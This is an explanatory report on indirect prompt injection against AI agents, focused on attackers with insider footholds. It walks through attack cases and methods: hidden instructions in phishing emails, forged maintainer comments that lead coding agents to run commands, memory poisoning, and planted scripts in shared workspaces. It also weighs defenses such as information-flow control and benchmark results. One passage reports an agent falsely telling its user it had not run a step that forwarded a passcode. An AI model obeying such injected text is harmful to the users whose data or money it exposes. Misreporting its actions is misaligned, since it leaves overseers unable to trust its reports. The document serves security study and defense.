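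EchoLeak has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known software flaw, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists its ratings. Microsoft and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both chose None for Privileges Required, which agrees with the table. They disagreed about how far the damage extended, so Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and NIST scored it 7.5.

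The field has a noticeable effect on the score. Both ratings use version 3.1 of CVSS, which turns each answer into a number. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak's effects spread beyond the vulnerable component, and for such flaws None counts as 0.85, Low as 0.68 and High as 0.50. The formula for the part of the score that measures ease of attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

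The final score is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. For EchoLeak, exploitability is about 3.9 and impact about 4.7, which gives 9.3. If the attack had required an ordinary account and nothing else had changed, exploitability would have been about 3.1 and the score 8.5, which is "high" instead of "critical". If it had required an administrator account, the score would have been 7.6.

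The formula doesn't distinguish one ordinary account from another. CERT/CC gives an older and a newer wording of the definition. Version 3.1 uses the older one, which covers only the privileges the attacker must have. An analyst who follows it could give the same rating, Low, to a GitHub account that takes five minutes to open and to membership of a company's Slack workspace, which may require getting a job there.

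The newer wording generally doesn't count accounts that attackers can create themselves as part of the attack, so the GitHub account would be rated None. But a guest in one Slack channel, an employee of ten years and a thief with that employee's password would all still be rated Low.

Attacks on agents that connect several services are also hard to rate, because the definition refers to privileges on "the vulnerable system". In the GitHub attack, the agent ran in Claude Desktop, where the attacker had no account, and read an issue on GitHub, where the attacker had one. An analyst could defend rating the privileges required as either None or Low, depending on which system they considered vulnerable. A business relationship counts only if it comes with a login.

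The total CVSS score doesn't show what access an attacker needs. Legit Security gives CamoLeak a 9.6. Under CVSS 3.1, that score can go to an attack that needs no account but does need some action by the victim, or to a somewhat less damaging attack that needs an ordinary account but no action by the victim. To find out what access the attack required, a reader has to check the individual ratings and then the write-up.

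### Injections on the public web

The attacks in the table are demonstrations, but Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for instructions that people had already placed on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the pages that the public archive Common Crawl collected in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked them, partly in groups of similar cases. That left 12,075 injections, and two other search services added about 3,300 more.

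For the Common Crawl injections, the researchers also worked out who had written the text:

| Who wrote it | Injections | Share | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Someone contributing content, such as a job advertisement | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| A user posting a comment | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

A site operator needs no access to anyone else's system. Contributors and commenters write on somebody else's site, usually through an account, so they are the closest in these data to attackers with prior access. They wrote about a fifth of the injections but appear on 106 of the 285 sites (37%). Their share of injections is smaller because an operator can put the same sentence on thousands of pages at once. Over half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with each page and visitors don't normally see.

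Many of these injections aren't attacks in the sense used in the table. Khodayari and colleagues count roughly 4,000 meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 meant to expose automated visitors, for example by telling them to return random numbers. About 1,500 are meant to improve somebody's reputation, which is closer to what the seller of Rivo did.

Few of these injections seem to work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rate was for smaller models reading plain text. When the page kept its structure, so that a model could see which text was a comment or a heading, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These trials used a summarizing task, so they are weak evidence about agents that can send email.

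### Phishing for two readers

Some criminals have begun to write phishing emails for the victim's AI assistant as well as the victim. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reports on a campaign that the email security company Barracuda described on October 7. The sample email included a password-protected attachment and its password, an old way of keeping filters from examining a file. It also contained hidden instructions for an assistant, which might then present the email as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary if the recipient had overlooked it.

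The attackers made the email look like ordinary internal correspondence. The sender's and recipient's addresses were the same, the message came from a public-sector domain, and it carried a trusted spam score. Mascellino doesn't say whether the attackers had taken over the mailbox or only forged its address, which would have required no foothold. The email could therefore belong at either end of the scale of footholds.

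Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task of changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then wire money to the attacker. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's article has no figures on how often assistants followed such instructions.

McHugh mentions another injection found in use, inside a piece of malware. It was meant to make an AI system that analyzes suspicious files declare the malware harmless. The attacker needed no account with the security company, because analysts collect malware and give it to their tools.

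### Why scans miss insiders

As in the table, most of the people who planted text in these observations needed no account in a victim's workspace. But neither kind of scan covers the places where insiders write, so the observations would look the same even if insider attacks were common.

Common Crawl collects pages that anyone can open. No public crawler reaches the message in the empty Slack channel, the ServiceNow ticket or the planning document that the thief using Marek's account might edit, because they are all behind a login. A filter on incoming external mail has a similar gap. An email from Marek's stolen account to Dana may never leave the company's own mail system, and an edit to a shared document isn't an email.

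The search terms are another limitation. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the model's task directly, but that figure partly reflects their method, because they searched for phrases that do this. A colleague who knows how Dana works could word the instruction as a routine request containing none of the 3,963 phrases. A scan of the company's files for the same phrases would miss it too.

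Victims may not report such attacks either. If Dana's assistant reads a colleague's document and then sends a file to the wrong person, she could easily take it for an ordinary mistake. To tell whether it was an attack, someone would need a record of what the assistant read, who wrote each piece and what the assistant did next. Employers and the companies that run workspaces could keep such records, but outside researchers rarely see them.

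Researchers could in principle study insider prompt injection from within organizations. Ho and colleagues' study of lateral phishing examined mail that employees had sent, which a scan of incoming mail would have missed. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of prompt injection, so the frequency of insider attacks is unknown.

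## How defenses treat text written by insiders

Some defenses against prompt injection decide whether to trust a text based on who wrote it, regardless of what it says. This is easier with strangers than with colleagues, because the system can distrust everything strangers write. If an employee's assistant trusts messages from a coworker's account, it also trusts messages from anyone who has stolen that coworker's password. If it distrusts messages from the account, it can't do much of the work requested in them.

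The most developed defense of this kind is information-flow control, which tracks source labels through an agent's work and blocks sensitive actions influenced by untrusted content. Researchers first proposed it for ordinary software in the 1970s.

### One email from two senders

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rule for agents. In its simplest form, every piece of text is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything the agent derives from a text keeps that text's label. When the agent combines texts, the result takes the least trusted label among them. The symbol ⊔ stands for combining:

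- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the software combines the labels of everything in the model's context, because nobody can say for certain which parts the model relied on. It allows the action only if the combined label is T.

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarize her new mail and send the summary to her manager. The mail includes the parking notice, with its hidden instructions to forward the draft accounts to an outside address. The company's system labels outside mail U and internal mail T.

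| | Notice from a stranger | Same notice from Marek's account |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | T | T |
| The notice | U | T |
| The context after the assistant reads it | T ⊔ U = U | T ⊔ T = T |
| Forwarding the accounts | Refused | Allowed |
| Sending Dana's summary | Refused | Allowed |

The model may follow the hidden instructions in either email. Even if it does, the software blocks the theft when the email comes from the stranger, but it also blocks the summary that Dana asked for. The software blocks neither the theft nor the summary when the email comes from Marek.

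### What a trusted label switches off

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can still send the summary. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and writes a summary into another variable. The planning model then sends the contents of that variable to Dana's manager without reading the notice. The decision to send and the choice of recipient are still T, and the policy can allow the message itself to be U. The hidden instructions might spoil the summary, for example by making it blank, but they can't make the agent forward the accounts.

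FIDES hides a text from the planning model only if reading it would make the context less trusted. An email labeled trusted (T) doesn't do that, so the model reads all of it, including any instructions an attacker has hidden there. The label therefore removes two protections, because the model sees the attacker's words and the software doesn't block what the model does next.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) describes an earlier design, f-secure, that has the same gap. F-secure separates a planner from the component that carries out its steps, and a monitor keeps untrusted text away from the planner. By default, f-secure treats anything from outside the system and its user as untrusted, but users can change this. The configuration used in the tests trusts messages from coworkers if the user's settings allow it. In one test, the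 user asked about budget emails, and the monitor let the planner read two trusted emails but held back a third, from an attacker. If the attacker had sent it from a trusted coworker's account, the monitor would have let the planner read it too.

Wu and colleagues prove that f-secure's plans don't depend on untrusted information. More exactly, take two sets of information, Q₁ and Q₂, that contain the same trusted items and differ only in the untrusted ones. For any request q and any sequence of steps π, the probability of that sequence is the same with either set:

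Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can change only untrusted information. If Marek's messages are trusted, an instruction planted in one of them changes trusted information, so the theorem no longer applies. The proof is still correct, but a company that turns on trust for coworkers can't cite it as protection against a stolen account.

The published tests of FIDES provide little evidence about attacks by colleagues, because they don't distinguish between senders. Costa et al. used the AgentDojo tests and labeled a field untrusted if any of the attacks targeted it. If an attack used the body of one email, they treated all email bodies as untrusted, whoever sent them. FIDES stopped every attack with its policies switched on, but the tests didn't cover a system that labels internal mail as trusted.

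Whether to trust shared documents is a similar choice. Costa and colleagues give a search of a corporate database as an example of a tool that returns trusted text. If Dana's company treats its document store the same way, it also trusts the planning file that Marek's thief edited.

CaMeL, a related defense, fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted content. It labels inputs by where they came from and checks each tool call against a policy when the call runs (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). Whoever writes the policy therefore decides whether an email from Marek counts as trusted. Even an untrusted email can supply a value that the plan asks for. If Dana tells the agent to pay the account number in Marek's message, the plan already includes a payment, and the attacker only has to change the number. The policy therefore has to specify whether the agent may pay an account number from that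 source.

### What a colleague may ask for

Chang and colleagues list nine dimensions along which prompt injections differ. The first is the source label, which they define as the status that the system's own policy gives to the source. The same email can therefore be trusted in one company and untrusted in another. Documents, memory entries, skills and messages from other agents can also be labeled trusted or untrusted.

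They add that a trusted label does not guarantee that the content is harmless or authorize every instruction in it. The user's task and the governing policy still limit what the agent may do. One of their examples is an email that reads "Please get back to me with the IPO details", which may be a proper request from a colleague or an injection from someone else. A colleague could also send it without being entitled to the details. Dana's assistant can infer from Marek's employment at the company that he may ask about the office party, but not that he may have the plans for a share sale.

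A label with only two values can't represent that difference. Chang and colleagues conclude that some cases, including insider threats and mislabeled sources, still require judgment from a classifier (a model that looks for injections). Information-flow control was attractive largely because it didn't depend on such judgment.

### A document changes after it gets its label

Even a company with a sensible policy can mislabel text. Suppose Dana's company labels the delivery schedule T because Dana created it in the company's own storage. The supplier's account manager later edits it. If the system assigns labels by the file's owner or location, the account manager's text is also labeled T.

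Labels follow text reliably only while the software that tracks them is handling it. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that appends an outside medical file to an internal clinical one. The combined file correctly becomes untrusted. If a doctor copies and pastes the same text by hand, f-secure does not detect the copying, so the internal file's label stays the same. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, make the general point that tracking protects only what it reaches, and that it "rarely reaches everywhere."

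The open-source agent OpenClaw marked web pages as untrusted but passed shared contacts and locations from chat messages to the model without that label, according to The Hacker News (2026). Yohann Sillam, a researcher at the security company Imperva, found that an attacker could hide commands in a shared contact. OpenClaw has since fixed this.

### A planted rule becomes a memory

An agent's memory can turn outside text into trusted text without anyone editing a document. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps its behavioral guidelines and accumulated knowledge in ordinary text files and loads them into the model's context at startup. Suppose a supplier's email causes Dana's agent to save a note that the supplier's invoices need no second check. The email was untrusted when the agent read it. The next morning, the agent reads the note from its own memory file, and nothing in the file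 shows that the note came from a supplier's email.

Chang and colleagues don't regard this as a weakness in information-flow control itself. The defense restricts what the email can do while the agent is reading it, but the planted rule takes effect in a later session. Stopping it requires control over what the agent writes to memory and how it uses those entries later. One approach, in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), is to label everything the agent writes to memory or retrieves from it. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (2026) proposes DASGuard, a tool that searches an agent's sensitive files for text that reads like instructions, checks whether it came from a trusted source, and removes it if it didn't.

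*DualView* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem stored indirect prompt injection. Some earlier defenses hide untrusted text in variables, but only inside the agent's context. When the agent saves the text to a file, it has to save the actual words, because people and other programs need to read them. When the agent opens the file again, the words come back as ordinary tool output.

DualView keeps two versions of each such file. Dana sees the original text, while the agent sees a symbol in place of each untrusted part, even after writing the file and reopening it. The software sends each tool call to the appropriate version and keeps the two synchronized. The same method covers the command line, the network and messages to other agents. In tests with OpenClaw, DualView blocked every injection, including the stored ones, and the agent completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as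 without protection.

DualView is designed to stop a remote attacker who plants text in external data. It preserves the distinction between trusted and untrusted text, but someone must first decide which text is trusted. If the agent accepts Marek's message as trusted, DualView has no untrusted text to hide, and a rule his thief planted can pass through memory as easily as it would without DualView.

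### A forged name

An outsider can also get an insider's standing by making the model misread who wrote something. Choi, Kim and colleagues call this technique agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). It works if the model mistakes the attacker's text for information supplied by one of its own tools, such as a sender's name, even if the model doesn't mistake the text for a command.

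They demonstrated it on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI:

1. A developer asks the agent to fix an error by following the advice of the project's maintainer in a GitHub issue. The developer names the maintainer because anyone with an account can post advice there.
2. The attacker has posted a comment in the issue. Partway through, its text imitates the end of one comment and the start of another, with the maintainer's name and role attached.
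3. The agent fetches the comments. GitHub reports one comment from the attacker, but the model sees two, the second apparently from the maintainer.
4. The agent runs the command in the forged comment on the developer's computer.

The attacker needed only a free GitHub account and a false name to be taken for the maintainer. The false name mattered because the agents refused suggestions that plainly came from an unknown user. The agents did ask for approval before running the command, but they said the maintainer had recommended it, which would probably satisfy most developers.

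Older injection attacks on databases work only if the attacker reproduces the exact punctuation that separates one field from the next. Forgeries aimed at language models can work without it. When Choi and colleagues replaced the quotation marks in their forgeries with dollar signs, GPT-5.2 still accepted 38.8% of them. Tools often mark quotation marks inside a message as ordinary characters so that conventional programs don't misread them, but the forgeries often worked on the models anyway.

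Choi and colleagues then added 108 forgeries to AgentDojo and tested them on a GPT-5.2 agent. The forgeries covered several kinds of data, including entries in a bank's transaction history, so the results aren't specific to senders' names.

| Defense | Forgeries that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random characters added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
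| Progent, which checks actions against written policies | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Ordinary injected instructions succeeded against the undefended agent only 0.2% of the time. A filter trained to spot such instructions caught none of the forgeries, which contained no suspicious commands. Newer models may do better, but Woohyuk Choi, one of the researchers, reports that a related attack still works on Claude Opus 4.8. In that attack, a fake product review makes a web-browsing agent click the wrong button.

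These forgeries work by misleading the model, so they work best where the defense relies on the model to determine which senders to trust. If software takes the sender from the mail server's records and labels the whole message accordingly, a forged name in the text doesn't change the label. But the label also has to stay attached through every later step. CaMeL's normal setting let 23.1% of the forgeries through because a bug dropped the label when the second model extracted a value from a message. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

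Marek's thief has no need to forge anything. The mail server will confirm that the message came from Marek's account, which is true.

### Controlling who can read the result

A defense can limit insider attacks without deciding whether to trust the writer. FIDES, for example, can label each text with the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines texts, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result.

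Suppose only Dana and her manager can open the salary list, and a message from Marek is readable by Dana and Marek. Anything based on both has one permitted reader:

{Dana, manager} ∩ {Dana, Marek} = {Dana}

If planted instructions tell the assistant to send Marek the salaries, the software blocks the transfer, even if it treats everything he writes as trusted. It would still let the assistant send him a budget that he could already open. The rule therefore blocks only the disclosures that would add harm. If ServiceNow's agents had applied it to the restricted ticket, they could not have copied the text into a ticket that the low-privileged user could read.

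Reader labels don't stop an agent from deleting files or sending a phishing link in Dana's name, because neither discloses anything secret. Costa and colleagues check the labels only before tool calls and treat an answer to the user as harmless, although they note that the check can cover answers too. In the 2024 attack on Slack AI, the key leaked through a link in an answer to the key's owner, who was allowed to see it. To catch this leak, the software would have to treat the link as a message to the website it points to.

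Label tracking can still let information leak. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable unless an account balance is high, then sends an email if the variable is unchanged. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so the unchanged variable is still labeled "public" even though the email reveals something about the balance.

Reader labels also block legitimate work. Dana may want to send salary figures to an auditor who has no access to the list. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could allow such exceptions when everything in the context is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended them. But if the context includes a trusted message from Marek, the exception may be his idea rather than Dana's.

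### Distrusting everyone

The simplest way to close the gap is to label all colleagues' text U. The FIDES tests labeled all email bodies this way, so their results give some idea of how much usefulness an agent would lose. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
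|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovers part of the loss, except in the travel tasks, where the policies already allowed many tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. It helps least when the agent has to read a message to know what to do next, as in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions. Dana might similarly ask an agent to "pay the invoice that Marek forwarded" or "make the changes my manager asked for".

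FIDES partly solves this problem by letting the second model read an email and return only yes or no to a question, such as whether the email asks for a meeting. A single yes or no cannot contain hidden instructions, so a policy could let the planning model act on it. That works for requests Dana's company has foreseen, but an unusual request from a colleague would still need her attention.

These figures come from an old model and may overstate how much the defenses reduce task completion today. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better design may help too. Garby and colleagues built an agent that always enforces its labels and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. The new agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

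*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines a blunter measure, in which the agent loses its riskier tools for the rest of the task as soon as it reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves that this prevents leaks beyond those the task itself would cause, provided that each injection triggers a single action and the attacker can't use the timing of messages. An assistant that only summarizes mail can still do its job under this restriction, but one that has to read a colleague's question and then reply can't.

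### Naming every editor

Costa and colleagues also describe a finer label that lists everyone who could have written a text. If Dana and Marek can edit one file and the supplier can edit another, the label on anything based on both files lists all three. The company could then restrict payments to those based only on text by Dana and her manager, while still letting Marek's text influence meeting times.

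This would have labeled the delivery schedule correctly from the moment the supplier got permission to edit it. It works badly for files that many people can edit. A planning page open to 10,000 employees would list them all as possible writers, and almost any useful rule would exclude it. Agents then couldn't act on the onboarding guides and project pages where companies keep their instructions. Listing only the people who edited the page would block less, but the system would need a reliable history of every change, including pasted text.

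A label with Marek's name on it also doesn't help detect that a thief is using his account. At most, it limits the thief to what the company trusts Marek to influence and gives investigators a list of what to check afterwards.

### Checking authority for each action

Another approach is to check whether anyone with the necessary authority wanted an action. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) recommends that every action trace back to the user's own instruction, and that any command in an email or document count only as information. Under that rule, it doesn't matter whether the parking notice came from a stranger or from Marek, because Dana didn't ask the agent to follow instructions from either of them.

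As with support tickets, the rule is harder to apply when Dana tells the assistant to deal with Marek's request. If the software interprets her instruction narrowly, the assistant can't take on delegated work, but a broad interpretation lets the thief using Marek's account add his own request.

Asking Dana to approve each sensitive action avoids the guesswork, but an attacker can misuse an approval that is too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the approval covers the next use of the email tool, whatever the message says. An injection uses that approval to send private data, and the software then blocks the real reply because the approval has been used. Tying the approval to the exact message prevents this. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a system in which the only component able to send email checks that the approval matches the request, is recent and hasn't been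 used before.

Exact approval rules out work that runs overnight, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Its effectiveness also depends on what the approver can see. Dana would probably notice the draft accounts going to an unfamiliar address. She would be less likely to question a change to a supplier's bank details if the assistant told her, correctly, that the request came from Marek's account. For that kind of action, phoning Marek is a better safeguard than adding another label.

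## What benchmarks assume about the attacker, and what insider tests find

Published benchmarks are fixed sets of test attacks that researchers run against different agents. Most would be little help to a company that wants to know how its assistants would handle a message from Marek's stolen account, because their designers didn't record whether the planted text came from a colleague or a stranger. A few studies from 2026 put the attacker inside the team. In one, agents leaked information to coworkers far more readily than to outsiders.

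### The label that benchmarks leave out

In November 2026 Chang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks on the nine dimensions of their taxonomy. They marked the source label as unknown for AgentDojo and for IPIArena, a collection of attacks from a public competition, because neither benchmark specifies whether the agent's system trusts the content that carries the attack.

The gap in AgentDojo matters more because so much other work relies on the benchmark. The tests of FIDES, the 108 forgeries by Choi and colleagues, and the attacks rewritten to fit the user's task all ran on AgentDojo. A defense can score well there even if no one has decided whether the emails come from inside the company.

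Chang and colleagues describe DualView's tests as the first benchmark to focus on the source label. The tests cover outsiders whose text comes to be trusted, but not insiders who are trusted from the start.

The reviewers also built a tool that labels attacks automatically and another that rewrites attacks to give them chosen properties. Both leave out the source label, which is understandable because each system sets its own labels. The labeling tool doesn't assess which sources a system trusts, and the rewriting tool keeps those assignments fixed. Researchers can now produce large numbers of attacks that wait for a condition or stick to the user's topic, but they still have to build insider versions by hand.

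### Who could write in AgentDojo

AgentDojo has four test suites, each set in a simulated environment such as a bank account or an office. Each test case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, and Chang and colleagues used 949 combinations. AgentDojo's public files mark where attack text can go without identifying who put it there. For each suite, the table lists the main kinds of other people's text that agents read, and the minimum foothold needed to write it.

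| Suite | Test cases | What the agent reads | Minimum foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 560 | Emails | None |
| | | Calendar entries | None, if they can arrive as invitations |
| | | Files in cloud storage | Permission to edit, or none if the user saves a stranger's file |
| Banking | 144 | Descriptions of incoming payments | A bank account to pay from |
| | | Bills and notices | A business relationship, or a good imitation of one |
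| Travel | 140 | Reviews of hotels, restaurants and car-hire firms | Free account, or a real booking on stricter sites |
| Slack | 105 | Web pages | None |
| | | Text in the chat workspace | Guest |

The footholds listed here are judgments based on how similar real products work, because the simulated bank and office have no rules about who may sign up. An outsider could write most of this text. The clearest exception is text in the chat workspace, where an attacker needs at least a guest account to post.

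The totals can't be divided among the rows because AgentDojo puts the attack text into every marked slot that the user's task should lead the agent to read. In one case, the text may appear both in a web page that a stranger could write and in a message that only a member or guest could post. If the attack works, the result doesn't show which copy the agent obeyed.

### Competitors who could see the conversation

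*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition that produced the IPIArena attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In each scenario, the attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source. The organizers chose places that an attacker "could plausibly control", including product reviews, advertisements, descriptions of pull requests and configuration files. Anyone with some money can place an advertisement, and a free account is enough to open a pull request on a public project, but changing a project's configuration file usually requires permission to edit the project or a maintainer who accepts the change. The published success rates combine results across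 all these levels of access.

The participants also knew far more than most real attackers, and more than most insiders, even though they had only an outsider's way in. They saw the user's whole conversation with the agent before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. In one scenario, a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A real marketer wouldn't know this message existed. Dana's colleagues might know about the contract, but they couldn't read her conversation with her assistant.

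Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are more permissive than real ones and treat the results as an upper bound for attacks on a single conversation turn. The bound doesn't cover attackers who adapt over several attempts, such as a colleague who sees how Dana's assistant reacts on Monday and tries something else on Tuesday.

Two other benchmarks in the review define the attacker more clearly. WASP tests agents that use websites through the ordinary graphical interface. Its attacker is a user who can post on the site but doesn't run it, so the minimum foothold is usually a free account. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 attacks from a public competition against an email assistant. Its attacker only has to send the victim an email, which requires no foothold. A good result on either benchmark is evidence of resistance to outsiders, although a colleague could use the same routes.

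### Inside the project folder

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of eight coding agents, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. One can change files in the workspace but can't reach the rest of the developer's computer. The other has no access to the computer and has to wait for the agent to fetch harmful content, such as a malicious web page.

A workspace here is a project folder, so someone can have text in it without having an account at the company. Software projects often include modules written by strangers, who can put files in the developer's workspace this way without dealing with the developer. These strangers would still be outsiders in the sense used for Slack or ServiceNow.

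Lee and colleagues compare the routes by how much control the attacker needs. Someone who controls the whole workspace can change its rule files, which hold standing instructions the agent loads with every request. All eight agents kept rule files there, and seven loaded them without notifying the user. Someone who controls only a few files has to get the agent to read them, but three agents included a list of all file names in every prompt, so an attacker could put the injection in a file name. An attacker who controls only a web page needs the least access, but the user had a chance to notice every web injection the researchers list.

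The researchers ran commands of their choice on five of the eight agents and stole data through four, without the user's approval. They tested whether each attack was possible but didn't measure how often it would work. Their comparison shows that greater access can make an attack harder to see as well as more powerful.

### An insider in a shared workspace

The most detailed test of insiders, *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, October 2026), simulates offices where agents work for investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers. It builds 180 attacks around 15 tasks from an existing benchmark. Each office has 115 to 328 files, along with email, chat and a calendar. A typical task is to work out how a delay in a client's spending would affect its cash.

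The attacker can create files in places shared with the victim, as an employee or an outside collaborator might. Depending on the attack, the attacker may also have some of these advantages:

- **Task keywords.** The attacker knows three or four terms from the user's request, such as the client's name and the type of analysis. A colleague could pick these up in ordinary conversation.
- **Knowledge of the tools.** The attacker knows how the agent's tools work and can write programs that use them. This doesn't include a login to the victim's accounts.
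- **A watching program.** The attacker runs a program that monitors activity in the shared folders and changes files while the agent works.
- **The user's permission.** The user has told the agent to follow instructions in the workspace or run a certain script, without knowing that the attacker controls it.

Yang and colleagues chose goals that the attacker couldn't achieve without the victim's agent, because each goal requires information or permissions that the attacker lacks, such as a confidential valuation or the right to send mail as the victim. Every successful attack therefore does some harm that the attacker couldn't have done alone. In many demonstrations, readers have to work out the added harm themselves.

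The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The exposure rate, measured only for attacks that depend on planted text, is the share of runs in which the agent reads that text. The table shows averages across 12 models.

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides write access | Exposure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in advance in a file, email, chat or calendar | Task keywords | 89% | 23% |
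| Script planted in advance, with a note telling the agent to run it | Task keywords, knowledge of the tools | 88% | 29% |
| Text planted while the agent works | A watching program | 62% | 17% |
| Script planted while the agent works | A watching program, knowledge of the tools | 49% | 20% |
| The same, when the user lets the agent follow instructions in files | All of that and the user's permission | 58% | 25% |
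| Replacement for a script the user asks the agent to run | Task keywords, knowledge of the tools, the user's permission | Not measured | 84% |
| The same, but the script asks the agent for information | The same | Not measured | 81% |
| General-purpose script supplied by the attacker | Knowledge of the tools, the user's permission | Not measured | 73% |

The first row is closest to what one of Dana's colleagues could do. Agents nearly always found the planted text, and they followed it in about a quarter of the runs where they read it. The rate varied widely between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash read the text in all 30 cases and never followed it, while GLM 5.3 Flash followed it in 67% of cases.

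Running the watching program takes more access than the phrase "write access" suggests. Many employees can edit shared documents, but far fewer can run a program that detects when somebody else's agent opens one. After the agent reads a file, the program hides it and puts a damaged-looking replacement in its place. The replacement leads the agent to the attacker's instructions, and the program later restores the original. The extra access didn't produce a higher success rate, partly because agents often didn't return to the replaced file.

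### Scripts that the user asked for

The average success rate over all 180 attacks was 41%, but it would be about 23% without the last three rows of the table. In those rows, the user asks the agent to run a named script that the attacker has written or replaced. The agent runs the malicious script because its user asked it to, not because it mistook a document for a request.

Organizations should worry about this kind of attack too, but it is closer to a poisoned download than to indirect prompt injection. To stop it, the agent would have to inspect the program before running it, and the results suggest that inspection helps. Attacks worked least often when the script was Python code that the agent could read, and more often when the attacker supplied it in compiled form.

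An agent can also give a false account of what it did. In one case, Sonnet 5 ran a replaced script, later read its code and found the part that forwarded an email containing a one-time passcode. It then told the user that it hadn't executed that part, but the victim's mailbox showed that the email had been sent. Under attack, the agents still earned an average of 0.76 out of 1 on the users' tasks, so good task performance doesn't show that an agent is safe.

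The models' overall success rates ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 58% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. These rates aren't directly comparable because the settings differed. For example, the two Claude models ran at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort.

### What a colleague's knowledge adds

Yang and colleagues also tested attacks with and without task keywords, using 20 cases for each of four models. The keywords let the attacker name a file after the client and the analysis instead of giving it a generic name.

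| Model | Exposure with keywords | Exposure without | Success with keywords | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 100% | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95% | 80% | 75% | 60% |

Keywords made little difference to success, which rose from 47.5% to 52.5% on average across the four models. Each case counts for five percentage points, so for three of the models success changed by only one case, and for one of those three it fell. Keywords seem to help by getting the planted text read more often rather than by making it more convincing, since agents that read the text obeyed it about 55% of the time with or without keywords.

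This doesn't establish how much an insider's knowledge helps an attacker. A colleague who had worked with Dana for a year would know much more than three or four keywords. An outsider could also guess some of those keywords, such as a client's name from a press release.

A second comparison was between the attacker in the main tests, who created a short new file with a relevant name, and one who inserted text into existing files. The second attacker had more information, including the user's complete request and a record of an earlier run, and could pick a file that the agent was likely to open.

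| Where the text was | GPT-5.6 Terra: exposure | Success | Gemini 3.6 Flash: exposure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New file with a relevant name | 85% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| Start of an existing file | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Existing file, near a relevant passage | 45% | 0% | 60% | 10% |

The attacker with less information did much better. The Word and PDF documents in these offices average 43 pages, and an agent that searches a document for one figure may never load the planted sentence. That explains only part of the difference, because agents that did read the planted text obeyed it in 25 of 36 runs when it was in a new file, but in only 4 of 29 when it was in an existing file. Perhaps an odd instruction stands out more in a long, genuine document than in a short note written around it.

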